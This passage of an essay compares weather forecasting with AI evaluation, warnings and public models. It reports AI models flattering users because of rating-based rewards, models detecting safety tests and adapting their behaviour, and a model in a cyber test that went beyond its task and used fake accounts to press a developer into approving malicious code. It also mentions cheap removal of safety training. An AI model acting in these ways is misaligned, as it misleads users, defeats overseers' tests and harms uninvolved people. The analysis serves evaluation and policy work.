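Later data do not settle the matter. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. The company's average overstatement of the chance of rain one day ahead had fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in warm months but risen from 1.4 to 3.2 in cool months. At most longer ranges, the company now understated the chance of rain. If it had a strong commercial reason to overstate that chance, the bias should have been more consistent, although the later study covered more places and left out same-day forecasts.

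The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% forecasts is better evidence of deliberate distortion. The company believed people would take 50% to mean that it didn't know. Where it rains on about a fifth of days, a 50% forecast is informative because it is well above the usual chance of rain, and Bickel and colleagues found that avoiding it made the forecasts worse. The company had some reason to worry about misunderstanding. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that only about half the public knew what a 20% chance of rain meant. Many people thought it meant rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

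Overstating the chance of rain can cost users money. Suppose a builder can cover fresh concrete for $100 or risk $1,000 of damage if it rains. Covering it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 5%, the expected damage is only $50, but a builder who trusts a forecast of 20% will spend $100 to prevent it.

### Training models to please

Language models can acquire a similar bias in post-training without anyone choosing it, because people often give high ratings to answers they like hearing.

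In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users in small trials had liked the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with it.

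In October 2025, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

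A simple example shows how ratings can produce this. Suppose users approve of 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that contradict them, and that the users are wrong 30% of the time. A model that always tells the truth gets an approval rate of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%

A model that always agrees gets 90% approval, though three in ten of its answers are wrong. If users never approve an answer they know misled them, flattery no longer raises its approval rate once more than a third of the misled users find out before they rate the answer. Someone planning a picnic finds out about the rain the same day, but someone with a bad business plan may not find out for years.

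Flattery by language models therefore does resemble The Weather Channel's bias, and the evidence about its cause is better, because OpenAI identified the reward that had contributed to it. Public ownership would remove the need to sell subscriptions, but a public developer that trained its model on user ratings would still get flattery, and it might also want popularity to defend its budget. To avoid flattery, any developer has to reward accuracy separately from approval.

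Rewarding good test results can also make them less reliable. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

### What a free yardstick adds

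Bickel and colleagues used the National Weather Service's free public forecasts to judge what two private companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, added to them. They collected almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 places from the three providers.

| Skill of rain forecasts, 2008–2010 | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| October–March, one day ahead | 46.9% | 42.0% |
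| Two days | 40.9% | 36.9% |
| Three days | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| April–September, one day ahead | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| Two days | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| Three days | 22.3% | 19.9% |

The comparison was slightly unfair to The Weather Channel, whose forecasts for the western states covered a period up to three hours further ahead. But the public service also did better in the Northeast, where the periods matched, and two of The Weather Channel's three regional wins came in the West, where its disadvantage was greatest. The researchers concluded that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the public forecast.

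Its forecasts were somewhat more convenient because they covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere, whereas the public forecast for the Pacific coast covered 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. in winter. CustomWeather forecast a full 24 hours, so its scores are not directly comparable. CustomWeather could usually distinguish chances of rain only one percentage point apart, but its forecasts for a week or more ahead were less accurate than using the local average as the forecast. When the researchers told its founder about problems with these forecasts, he or she agreed that the method needed improvement.

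The public forecast also had faults. In the warm months, its average chance of rain three days ahead was 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. The agency's website did not show a 0% chance and rarely showed 10%, so the researchers counted every blank as zero, which may explain part of the gap. The agency's 20% forecasts were nearly right one day ahead, which fits the praise for its calibration in Silver's book, but most of its other forecasts missed the researchers' strict standard.

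A baseline also does not guarantee a clear winner. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of public and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found that none was clearly best.

A public language model could play the same role for tasks with agreed answers. If the public model got 20% of a set of tax questions wrong and a paid model got 15% wrong, the paid model would make a quarter fewer errors. A buyer could then decide whether that was worth the price. Since the public model's weights would be published, anyone could repeat the test years later on the same model.

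A company's open-weight model could also do most of this, and would probably be a more demanding baseline because it would be closer to the frontier. The advantage of models such as Apertus and OLMo is that their training data is published, so researchers can check whether it included the test questions. They usually can't do that for a company's model.

### Questions without a daily answer

Many answers from language models can't be checked against a measurement, the way a rainfall forecast can be checked against a rain gauge. Two good lawyers may disagree about whether a contract is wise, and nobody can observe how a user's life would have gone with different advice. Evaluators can have a panel of experts or another model grade the answers, but this measures agreement with the graders.

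Measurement can be difficult even when a task has a right answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

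These figures depend on how long people need for the tasks. METR averages the times of the people who succeed, but sometimes only a few people have tried a task, or nobody has completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation included failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is therefore more certain than any model's time horizon.

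Predictions of rare disasters are even harder to score. Meteorologists can check a 20% forecast because they issue thousands of them, but nobody can check the calibration of a claim that a new model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. After 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service handling ten million agent tasks a day would have about 10,000 serious failures a day.

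### Models that recognise a test

Scoring a forecast does not change the weather, but a language model can behave differently if something in a test reveals that it is a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

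Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will see a failure rate of 0.2%. If the model recognised 99 tests out of 100, they would see the same 0.2% when the true rate was 20%. More tests of the same kind would measure the 0.2% more precisely, but evaluators still could not tell which case was true.

Making tests more realistic helps, but it can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on so that the model would have the tools of a real attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people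 and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access. The institute resumed most of its work after making these changes. These measures protect the public, but they may make a test easier to distinguish from real use.

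XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being tested. A better score is consistent with both explanations, a problem that doesn't usually arise when scoring rain forecasts.

### What METR could check

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that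 its methods would detect a higher risk.

This result is useful because, if weak abilities are the main reason for the low risk, the risk may not stay low as models improve. The reviewers had also seen examples, missing from the public report, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

But the review, which METR described as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR could test whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, but had little chance of finding a problem the company had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

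METR had much more access for two assessments in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still had to trust its judgment of evidence they couldn't see.

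Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and automated research in May 2026, and expected Anthropic to revise its public reports on both subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the weather centres' exchange of scores, but it depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

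Bickel and Kim copied The Weather Channel's forecasts from a public website and checked them against government measurements, so they did not depend on the company's permission in the same way. The company's help was useful mainly for explaining the results.

### Public evaluation without a public model

Bickel and Kim found the rain bias using only the company's forecasts and a trustworthy record of the rain. The later study needed the public forecast as well, to test whether the company added anything to what people could get free. Most of the safety benefit of scoring therefore comes from public measurement, which a government can pay for without building a model.

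AISI already does so. To be as independent as Bickel and Kim were, a public evaluator would need a legal right to test models before and after release, questions that developers had never seen, and some access to records of real use, with protection for users' privacy. It would also need the right to publish its conclusions without a company's approval. Some details, especially those that would help attackers, would have to stay secret, but the evaluator should decide which.

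A public model would add a permanent baseline and a fully documented model for research. Building one would also give officials experience that might make them better examiners. These are real benefits, but building a public model would not show officials how a private model behaves. A government that could fund either a public model or evaluation, but not both, would probably improve safety more by funding evaluation.

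If a government pays both to build models and to score them, different people should do the two jobs. The National Research Council wanted the National Weather Service to remain the official source of standards for collecting and verifying weather data, but found that the agency's own checks could be poor. One of the agency's computer systems counted a single fallen six-foot tree as confirmation of a warning of winds of 55 knots or more.

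## Warnings, and responsibility for safety

Most forecasts stay useful for hours, but a severe weather warning may have to reach people within minutes, and it protects them only if they act on it. Governments have therefore made rules about who may issue warnings and who must pass them on.

### How a tornado warning begins

In the United States, forecasters in the National Weather Service's local offices issue tornado warnings. A forecaster watches a Doppler radar, which measures how fast rain is moving towards or away from it. Fast movement in opposite directions at neighbouring points means the storm is rotating. Trained volunteers may also phone in what they see. If a tornado seems to be forming, the forecaster marks the area at risk on a map and sends out a message with the place, an expiry time and advice. A tornado watch, which usually comes hours earlier, means only that the weather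 could produce tornadoes.

The government installed 158 of these radars between 1990 and 1997. NOAA's *Tornado Detection and Warnings* credits them as a main reason the warning time before a tornado rose from less than five minutes to 13. For flash floods, warning time rose from 14 minutes to 54.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether the radars saved lives. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 1999 that struck before the local office got its radar with those that struck afterwards, as Phys.org's *Study: New radar system cut tornado deaths* (2005) explains. According to NOAA, they found 45% fewer deaths after the radars arrived. Offices got their radars in different years, so a single quiet tornado season could not have caused the drop. But the weather service was also modernising its computers and offices in the same period, which may explain part of it.

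### One official source

WMO's *Artificial intelligence* states that national weather services "must remain the authoritative source" of public warnings and that human experts remain responsible for judging what AI forecasts mean. Under this principle, anyone may forecast, but only one body issues the official warning. People often look for confirmation before they evacuate or take shelter, so conflicting warnings can delay them. A single source also makes it clear who is accountable for failing to issue a necessary warning.

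Countries differ on who may issue weather warnings. China allows only official weather stations to issue public warnings, and South Africa makes it an offence to issue a severe weather warning without the national service's permission. In the United States, companies may issue their own warnings, but the law punishes anyone who passes one off as the government's.

The principle does not limit who may deliver a warning. WMO wants media and private services everywhere to spread official warnings quickly. It has long promoted the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard message format with labelled fields for the hazard, place and time. Computers can relay these messages without anyone retyping them.

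Services that relay official warnings relay mistakes just as quickly. The National Research Council heard of a significant number of formatting errors in American warnings, such as headers that did not match the text below them, and found no apparent penalty for the offices that made them. In February 2018 AccuWeather's phone app warned users on the East Coast of a tsunami. The message was a government agency's routine test, and the company and the agency blamed each other.

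### What broadcasters add

Sixty tornadoes struck Kansas and Oklahoma on 3 May 1999, destroying more than 2,000 homes, damaging another 7,000 and killing at least 45 people. According to the National Research Council, television stations in Oklahoma City stayed on the air throughout. They passed on the weather service's warnings, told viewers what to do, showed the tornadoes live and used their own radars to estimate when each storm would arrive. As the tornadoes crossed the area, 76% of households were getting information from television or radio.

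Harold Brooks, a scientist at NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory, thought the loss of life might have been 15 to 20 times higher without this cooperation, or about 675 to 900 deaths. The council quotes his judgement without giving any calculation to support it. The estimate covers the cooperation as a whole, so it cannot show how many lives the stations' own radars and cameras saved beyond those the official warnings saved.

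The council put the success down partly to existing good relations between the forecast office and the stations. Private broadcasters can also contradict official advice. On 31 May 2013 a television meteorologist in the same city told viewers without an underground shelter to drive south, away from an approaching tornado. The standard advice was to shelter in an inner room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building. Many people drove, and traffic jams left them stuck in the open, but the tornado died out before it reached the city.

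Selling warnings raises a question of fairness. After a tornado hit Moore, Oklahoma, in March 2015, AccuWeather said it had alerted its paying clients there 12 minutes ahead, while the weather service's warning came late. Giving the weather service a legal monopoly on warnings would have left those clients without an early warning too. Requiring AccuWeather to tell the weather service at once would have helped everyone else, but it would also have given away part of what the clients were paying for.

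### Who must carry a warning, and who is liable

American broadcasters must carry a national emergency message from the president, but they can choose whether to carry weather alerts. Mobile phone companies can also choose whether to join the federal system that sends alerts to every phone in an area. The large ones have joined, but customers can turn off weather alerts. Since June 2022, by contrast, European Union member states with a public warning system have had to make mobile operators deliver its alerts.

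The 2006 American law on phone alerts protects participating phone companies from lawsuits over the alerts. This is reasonable, because the companies do not write the warnings and might refuse to carry them if they feared lawsuits.

The government is also hard to sue. In 1980 fishermen drowned in a storm off New England, near a weather buoy with a faulty wind sensor that NOAA had not repaired. A trial judge awarded their families $1.25 million, but an appeal court overturned the award in 1986. It held that decisions about maintaining the buoy involved policy judgement, and Americans cannot sue the federal government over such decisions. Forecasters can therefore warn, or decide not to warn, without thinking about damages. The families of people who die after a bad forecast have to rely on Congress and the press.

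### How accuracy affects deaths

Ordinary forecasts save lives too. Extreme heat and cold kill, and people can prepare if they know what is coming. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) examines whether more people died on days when the forecast was wrong, after allowing for the temperature itself. It matches deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the local temperature and the National Weather Service's forecast from the day before.

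Forecasts that were too mild raised the number of deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not lower it. Errors in opposite directions therefore do not cancel out. If e is the forecast error and h(e) is the risk of death on a day with a given temperature, then for small errors that average zero, the average risk is approximately

h(0) + ½ × h″(0) × (variance of e)

The term h″(0) measures how sharply the risk curve bends upwards around an accurate forecast. The researchers found that it does bend upwards, and that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year. Halving the typical error cuts the variance by three quarters. If the approximation holds, all the day-ahead temperature errors together therefore cost about

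2,200 / 0.75 ≈ 2,900 lives a year

Shrader and colleagues also found that electricity use and how people spend their time change in response to forecasts, which supports the idea that people act on them. Official heat warnings explained little of the effect. After subtracting the cost of acting on forecasts, they valued halving the error at $2.1 billion a year, about twice the weather service's yearly budget. This figure is a guide to what the improvement is worth, but an agency could not promise that return because nobody has tried to halve the error at that price.

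The benefit comes from accuracy and wide use, so a private forecast that was equally accurate, and that as many people saw and believed, should save as many lives.

Forecasters cannot make up for poor accuracy by warning more often. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people, other things equal. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warning times, so a service that warned earlier but was wrong more often would probably not save more lives overall.

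### Texas, July 2025

The floods of 4 July 2025 in the Texas Hill Country killed at least 135 people, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The National Weather Service had issued a Flood Watch early the previous afternoon. The state's emergency agency sent alerts to local governments, moved staff and equipment into place and held planning calls. At 1:14 a.m. the weather service issued a Flash Flood Warning that named the community of Hunt.

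Officials in Kerr County, where Hunt is located, effectively disregarded the state's alerts. The head of the county government was away, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep with no deputy on watch. Local officials sent no flash flood alerts to phones and later said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf", according to ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026). Research on false alarms gives some support to that worry, but it is a reason to choose alerts carefully rather than send none.

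At Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt, 28 people died. The camp's written plan was for campers to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. Campers and counsellors could not keep phones there, and nobody used the loudspeakers to order an evacuation. The evacuation began shortly after 3 a.m., nearly two hours after the warning. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded that until then everyone had time to walk the short distance to higher ground.

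Skinner (2026), in *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal*, describes the weather service's warnings as timely and notes that nobody has shown that staff cuts that year caused or worsened the disaster. However, the post of the meteorologist who works with local emergency officials was vacant. A more accurate forecast might have helped, but the people who received the existing one did not act on it.

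The same region flooded again in July 2026. This time new sirens sounded, Kerr County sent four phone alerts, and the city of Kerrville sent one. At least two people died. ABC News quotes a Kerrville resident who got warnings "about every two hours" and preferred too many to too few. The drop in deaths doesn't show how much the new system helped, because the floods were different and people remembered the previous year.

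The improvements did not reach everybody. The Associated Press found no local phone alerts from agencies in Uvalde County, and a woman in Batesville slept through several calls from a friend because her phone was on do-not-disturb. *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system* (Mallonee, 2026) describes a man who checked a new river-monitoring website at midnight, felt reassured and went to bed. A neighbour woke him four hours later, after the river had risen 25 feet upstream. *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven't addressed training* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that a bill to require minimum training for local emergency coordinators had failed, although the state's emergency chief had repeatedly asked for it.

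### When the provider is the source of the danger

A weather service warns of dangers that it did not create and cannot stop, and it gains nothing by keeping quiet about a tornado. But a company that finds its model giving dangerous medical advice has created the danger itself, and it may lose customers or face lawsuits if it warns the public. It can also change or withdraw the model, much as a carmaker can repair or recall cars with faulty brakes.

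Some dangers from AI come from people who misuse it, and others come from faults in the models themselves. When criminals start using cloned voices to defraud people by phone, a government can act like a weather service by collecting reports, confirming the pattern and telling the public what to look out for. When a model has a fault, the company that built it has a conflict of interest, so someone outside the company needs the power to make it disclose and repair the fault. Public ownership would not remove this conflict, because an agency that built a model would have to warn people about its own work and might fear for its budget.

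Legal immunity is also less suitable for developers than for forecasters. Fear of lawsuits may lead a forecaster to hold back a useful warning, but it gives a developer a reason to test the product. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules make producers of software, including AI, liable for damage caused by defects. The rules exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a public model might therefore face less liability than a company whose model has the same fault.

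### What a public model might make safer

Supporters of public models expect several safety gains, and the evidence is strongest for open training records. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of links to pictures. Outsiders could find the abusive material because LAION had published the collection. LAION withdrew it and issued a cleaned version in 2024, but could not clean the models others had already trained on the original.

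Control over training data can also make a safeguard last longer. In 2025 EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological weapons before training some small models. This filtering withstood far more hostile retraining than safeguards added after training, and it did not harm the models' other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The result supports Tan and colleagues' point that developers settle much of a model's safety when they choose its data. A private developer could filter its data the same way, but outsiders would need its records to check the result.

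The claim that a public developer would feel less pressure to release early is plausible but largely untested. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, and a public body would not be competing for subscribers. But politicians also set deadlines. The American government opened its health insurance website, healthcare.gov, on the planned date in October 2013 without adequate testing, and it failed at once. ECMWF, by contrast, set aside months to test its latest forecast model. It has steady funding and users who would notice a bad upgrade the next morning. A public AI project funded by short-term grants would have neither.

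Letting the public help decide how a model behaves seems workable. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on those rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and did equally well in language and mathematics. A private company ran this experiment, so such consultation does not require a public model. But a company can stop consulting the public whenever it likes, and public ownership could make consultation a duty.

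Safety researchers would gain access they often lack now. Tan and colleagues point out that outside testers of a private model may not know which version they are testing or whether it matches the one customers use, and that the company can withdraw their access. They propose making audit access a condition of public funding, with an archive of every version. They also cite four "AI Assurance Levels" from a new institute for AI auditing. Level 1 is limited outside testing, which is roughly current practice, and level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Tan and colleagues think public AI could make level 3 or 4 normal.

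Researchers have already learned a lot from companies' open-weight models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 such models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. The discovery helps explain how safety training works, but it also gave people a way to undo that training with little computing power, because erasing the pattern stopped most refusals.

### How public models do in safety tests

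In 2024 Ai2, the partly public American institute behind OLMo, gave one of Meta's base models its own post-training, called Tülu 3, and compared the result with Meta's finished version of the same model. Ai2's version averaged 85.5% on six safety tests, and Meta's averaged 75.2%. A nonprofit can therefore match or beat a large company on tests of this kind, though Ai2 chose the tests. Ai2's model had scored 93.1% at an earlier stage of training, so the later training that made it more useful also made it somewhat less safe.

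The case for Apertus rests more on its openness than on comparative results. Tan and colleagues report no safety scores for it, and they concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many open models are research products, and volunteers and underfunded institutions cannot keep paying for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or monitoring after release.

A fair comparison would give Apertus and a private model of similar size the same tests in several languages, because safety training done mostly in English can fail in others. The South-East Asian language tests that AI Singapore helped develop would be a good starting point, since safety is one of their five parts.

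### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, but a developer that has published the weights can only issue a corrected version and ask people to switch. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a public model and 95% of them replace a faulty version within a month of a safety notice. The other 500 still have the fault, and anyone who wants to exploit it can keep the old file.

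Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Filtering the training data makes this harder, but it works only for knowledge the model can do without. For example, a model that helps people fix software has to be good at finding faults, and attackers can use that same ability.

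How much harm a public release adds depends on what people can already download. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Defenders therefore have about half a year after a new ability appears in a closed model before anyone can run a similar model without restrictions. Today's public models are much further behind the best closed models than other open-weight models are. Releasing one gives attackers little, because companies have already published better models that nobody can recall either.

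If a government published the weights of a model that matched the frontier, it would remove the half-year delay. Supporters who want public models to be open, safe and as good as the best private ones therefore have conflicting goals. The government could instead keep the weights of its strongest model private and offer only a service, as companies do. It could then correct faults and cut off abusers, but outside researchers would lose some of the access that made the public model attractive.

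A public model that stays behind private models also does not reduce the most serious risks. If a private company's newest model can do something dangerous, an older public model does not prevent it or help officials learn about it.

### Duties for private developers

A public mandate on private firms covers the models that people actually use, and it resembles the warning system more closely than a public model does. The European Union's AI Act already imposes one on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. By the earlier estimates, Apertus falls below the threshold, while training Meta's largest 2024 model took nearly four times the threshold.

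A voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with floods and fires.

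These laws get information to officials, which is the first half of a warning system, but they do much less to get it to the public. The California office is to publish a yearly summary without the companies' names, which may help lawmakers but will come too late to protect a user.

A public body could confirm faults in models and publish official safety notices in a standard format that names the affected versions, the kind of harm and the remedy. Chat services, companies that host open-weight models and websites that distribute the weights would have to show the notices to the people affected, much as European mobile operators have to deliver flood alerts. The notices would need to be rare and specific, because a permanent warning of possible mistakes under every chat gives users no reason to take more care on one day than on another.

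The American version of the one-official-source principle would suit AI better than the Chinese one. Everyone can see the same storm on radar, but a company usually holds most of the evidence about its own model, and experts disagree about what that evidence means. Independent researchers should therefore remain free to publish warnings, as long as they do not present them as official. They may have to withhold the details of a fault that attackers could use until the developer has fixed it.

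Evaluation before release has no real counterpart in weather, because nobody can inspect a storm before it forms or prevent it from arriving. It is the main safety advantage AI regulators have over forecasters, and it matters most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. It also gives officials power over what companies may publish, and the United States government has begun to use such power.

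Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential, but argue that it cannot guarantee people access to AI or a say in it. That is a good reason to want public provision for purposes other than safety. For safety, the mandate does more, because it covers the most capable models and does not depend on people choosing a public alternative.

Warnings about models would still need someone responsible for acting on them. Kerr County received its warnings in time, but nobody on duty had that job. Since 2021 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published a list of software flaws that attackers are using, and federal agencies have to fix each one by a set date. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients would need a named person who receives the notices and has the authority to switch the model off.

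## Redundancy and shared errors

A hospital that switches off a faulty model needs a replacement that doesn't have the same fault. Hurricane forecasters have a similar problem every day, because each of their models is sometimes badly wrong, so they use several models at once, most of them run by governments.

### Why forecasters average their models

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the US National Weather Service, relies heavily on a consensus, an average of the storm positions that different models predict. *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, lists six members of the center's simple track consensus. Two come from NOAA and one each from the US Navy, ECMWF, the British Met Office and Google DeepMind. The center can compute the average from as few as two of the six, so it still has a consensus when some forecasts arrive late or not at all. It also uses a corrected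 consensus, which gives more weight to models with better records and tries to remove their usual biases.

Averaging works because some errors cancel. If one model puts a storm 100 kilometres too far west and another puts it 60 kilometres too far east, their average is only 20 kilometres too far west. The centres' models make different errors partly because they use different grids, data assimilation methods and formulas for thunderstorms, which are too small for a global grid to show properly.

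Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the models' predicted tracks with where the storms of 2025 actually went. Converted to kilometres, some of the average errors were:

| Track error in 2025 (km) | Atlantic, 2 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American global model | 146 | 671 | 101 | 295 |
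| Canadian global model | 170 | 333 | 118 | 395 |
| ECMWF | 121 | 323 | 100 | 252 |
| Simple consensus | 111 | 351 | 83 | 238 |
| Corrected consensus | 97 | 301 | 80 | 225 |
| Google DeepMind | 77 | 321 | 72 | 162 |
| Official human forecast | 91 | 312 | 76 | 207 |

Two days ahead, the simple consensus beat all three government models in both oceans. Five days ahead in the Atlantic, it did worse than the ECMWF and Canadian models. That comparison covers only 59 forecasts, but it shows a risk of equal weighting: a model that is doing badly counts as much as the others. The corrected consensus beat the government models in every column.

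In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, Atlantic forecasters had no better guide to a storm's track than the consensus. The best single model, ECMWF's, had about 5% less skill than the consensus at most ranges. This comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which arrived only in 2025 and beat both kinds of consensus at most ranges that year. It was ahead on track again in the 2026 season up to early September, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

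A single model can therefore beat an average of much worse models, but it may still be worth combining with them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), by staff of DeepMind, the National Hurricane Center and others, found that adding DeepMind's model to a weighted consensus improved the consensus substantially. Lowry reports that the most accurate guide to wind strength in 2026 was the corrected consensus, whose June list of members did not include DeepMind's model.

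### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose n models are equally good. Each has errors that average zero, with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 the models always make the same error. The variance of the average contains n terms for the models' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

[n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

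If five models have errors with variance s² and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, averaging their outputs reduces the error variance to 0.36s². With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84s². The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by 40% in the first case and 8% in the second.

Adding models reduces only the second term in the brackets, so two models with a correlation of 0.2 are better than a hundred with a correlation of 0.8. The average of the two has a variance of 0.6s², compared with 0.802s² for the hundred.

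Independence can also make a weaker model worth having. Suppose the weaker of two models has a typical error b times as large as the better one's. Their plain average beats the better model alone if

b² + 2rb < 3

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the weaker model helps even when its typical error is 50% larger than the stronger model's. At a correlation of 0.8, it helps only if its typical error is no more than about 10% larger. A public model that trails the best private ones could still be useful as a second opinion, but only if it makes different mistakes.

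The six members of the hurricane consensus are less independent than they look. DeepMind's model starts each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, and the Navy's model starts from the estimate used by the American global model. An error in either estimate affects at least two members.

Models from different centres can also fail together because they use the same general method. Before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026, the American and European physics-based models both put its landfall too far west and at least a day too late. The AI models leaned east and did much better, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). Averaging the two physics-based models could not have corrected their shared error, but the AI models gave forecasters an alternative. The analysis is preliminary and comes from a private weather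 company. Isaias was also the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so it is more an illustration than a test.

### AI forecasters that learned from the same record

AI weather models also share a source of error, their training data. The National Hurricane Center's June list includes seven AI models, from NOAA, ECMWF and Google, and all seven were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction (or "reanalysis") of past weather.

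*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, notes that ERA5 underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre, and models trained on it tend to underestimate them too. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well but predicted wind strength less accurately than a simple rule based on past storms. Averaging several such models would still give wind speeds that are too low, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

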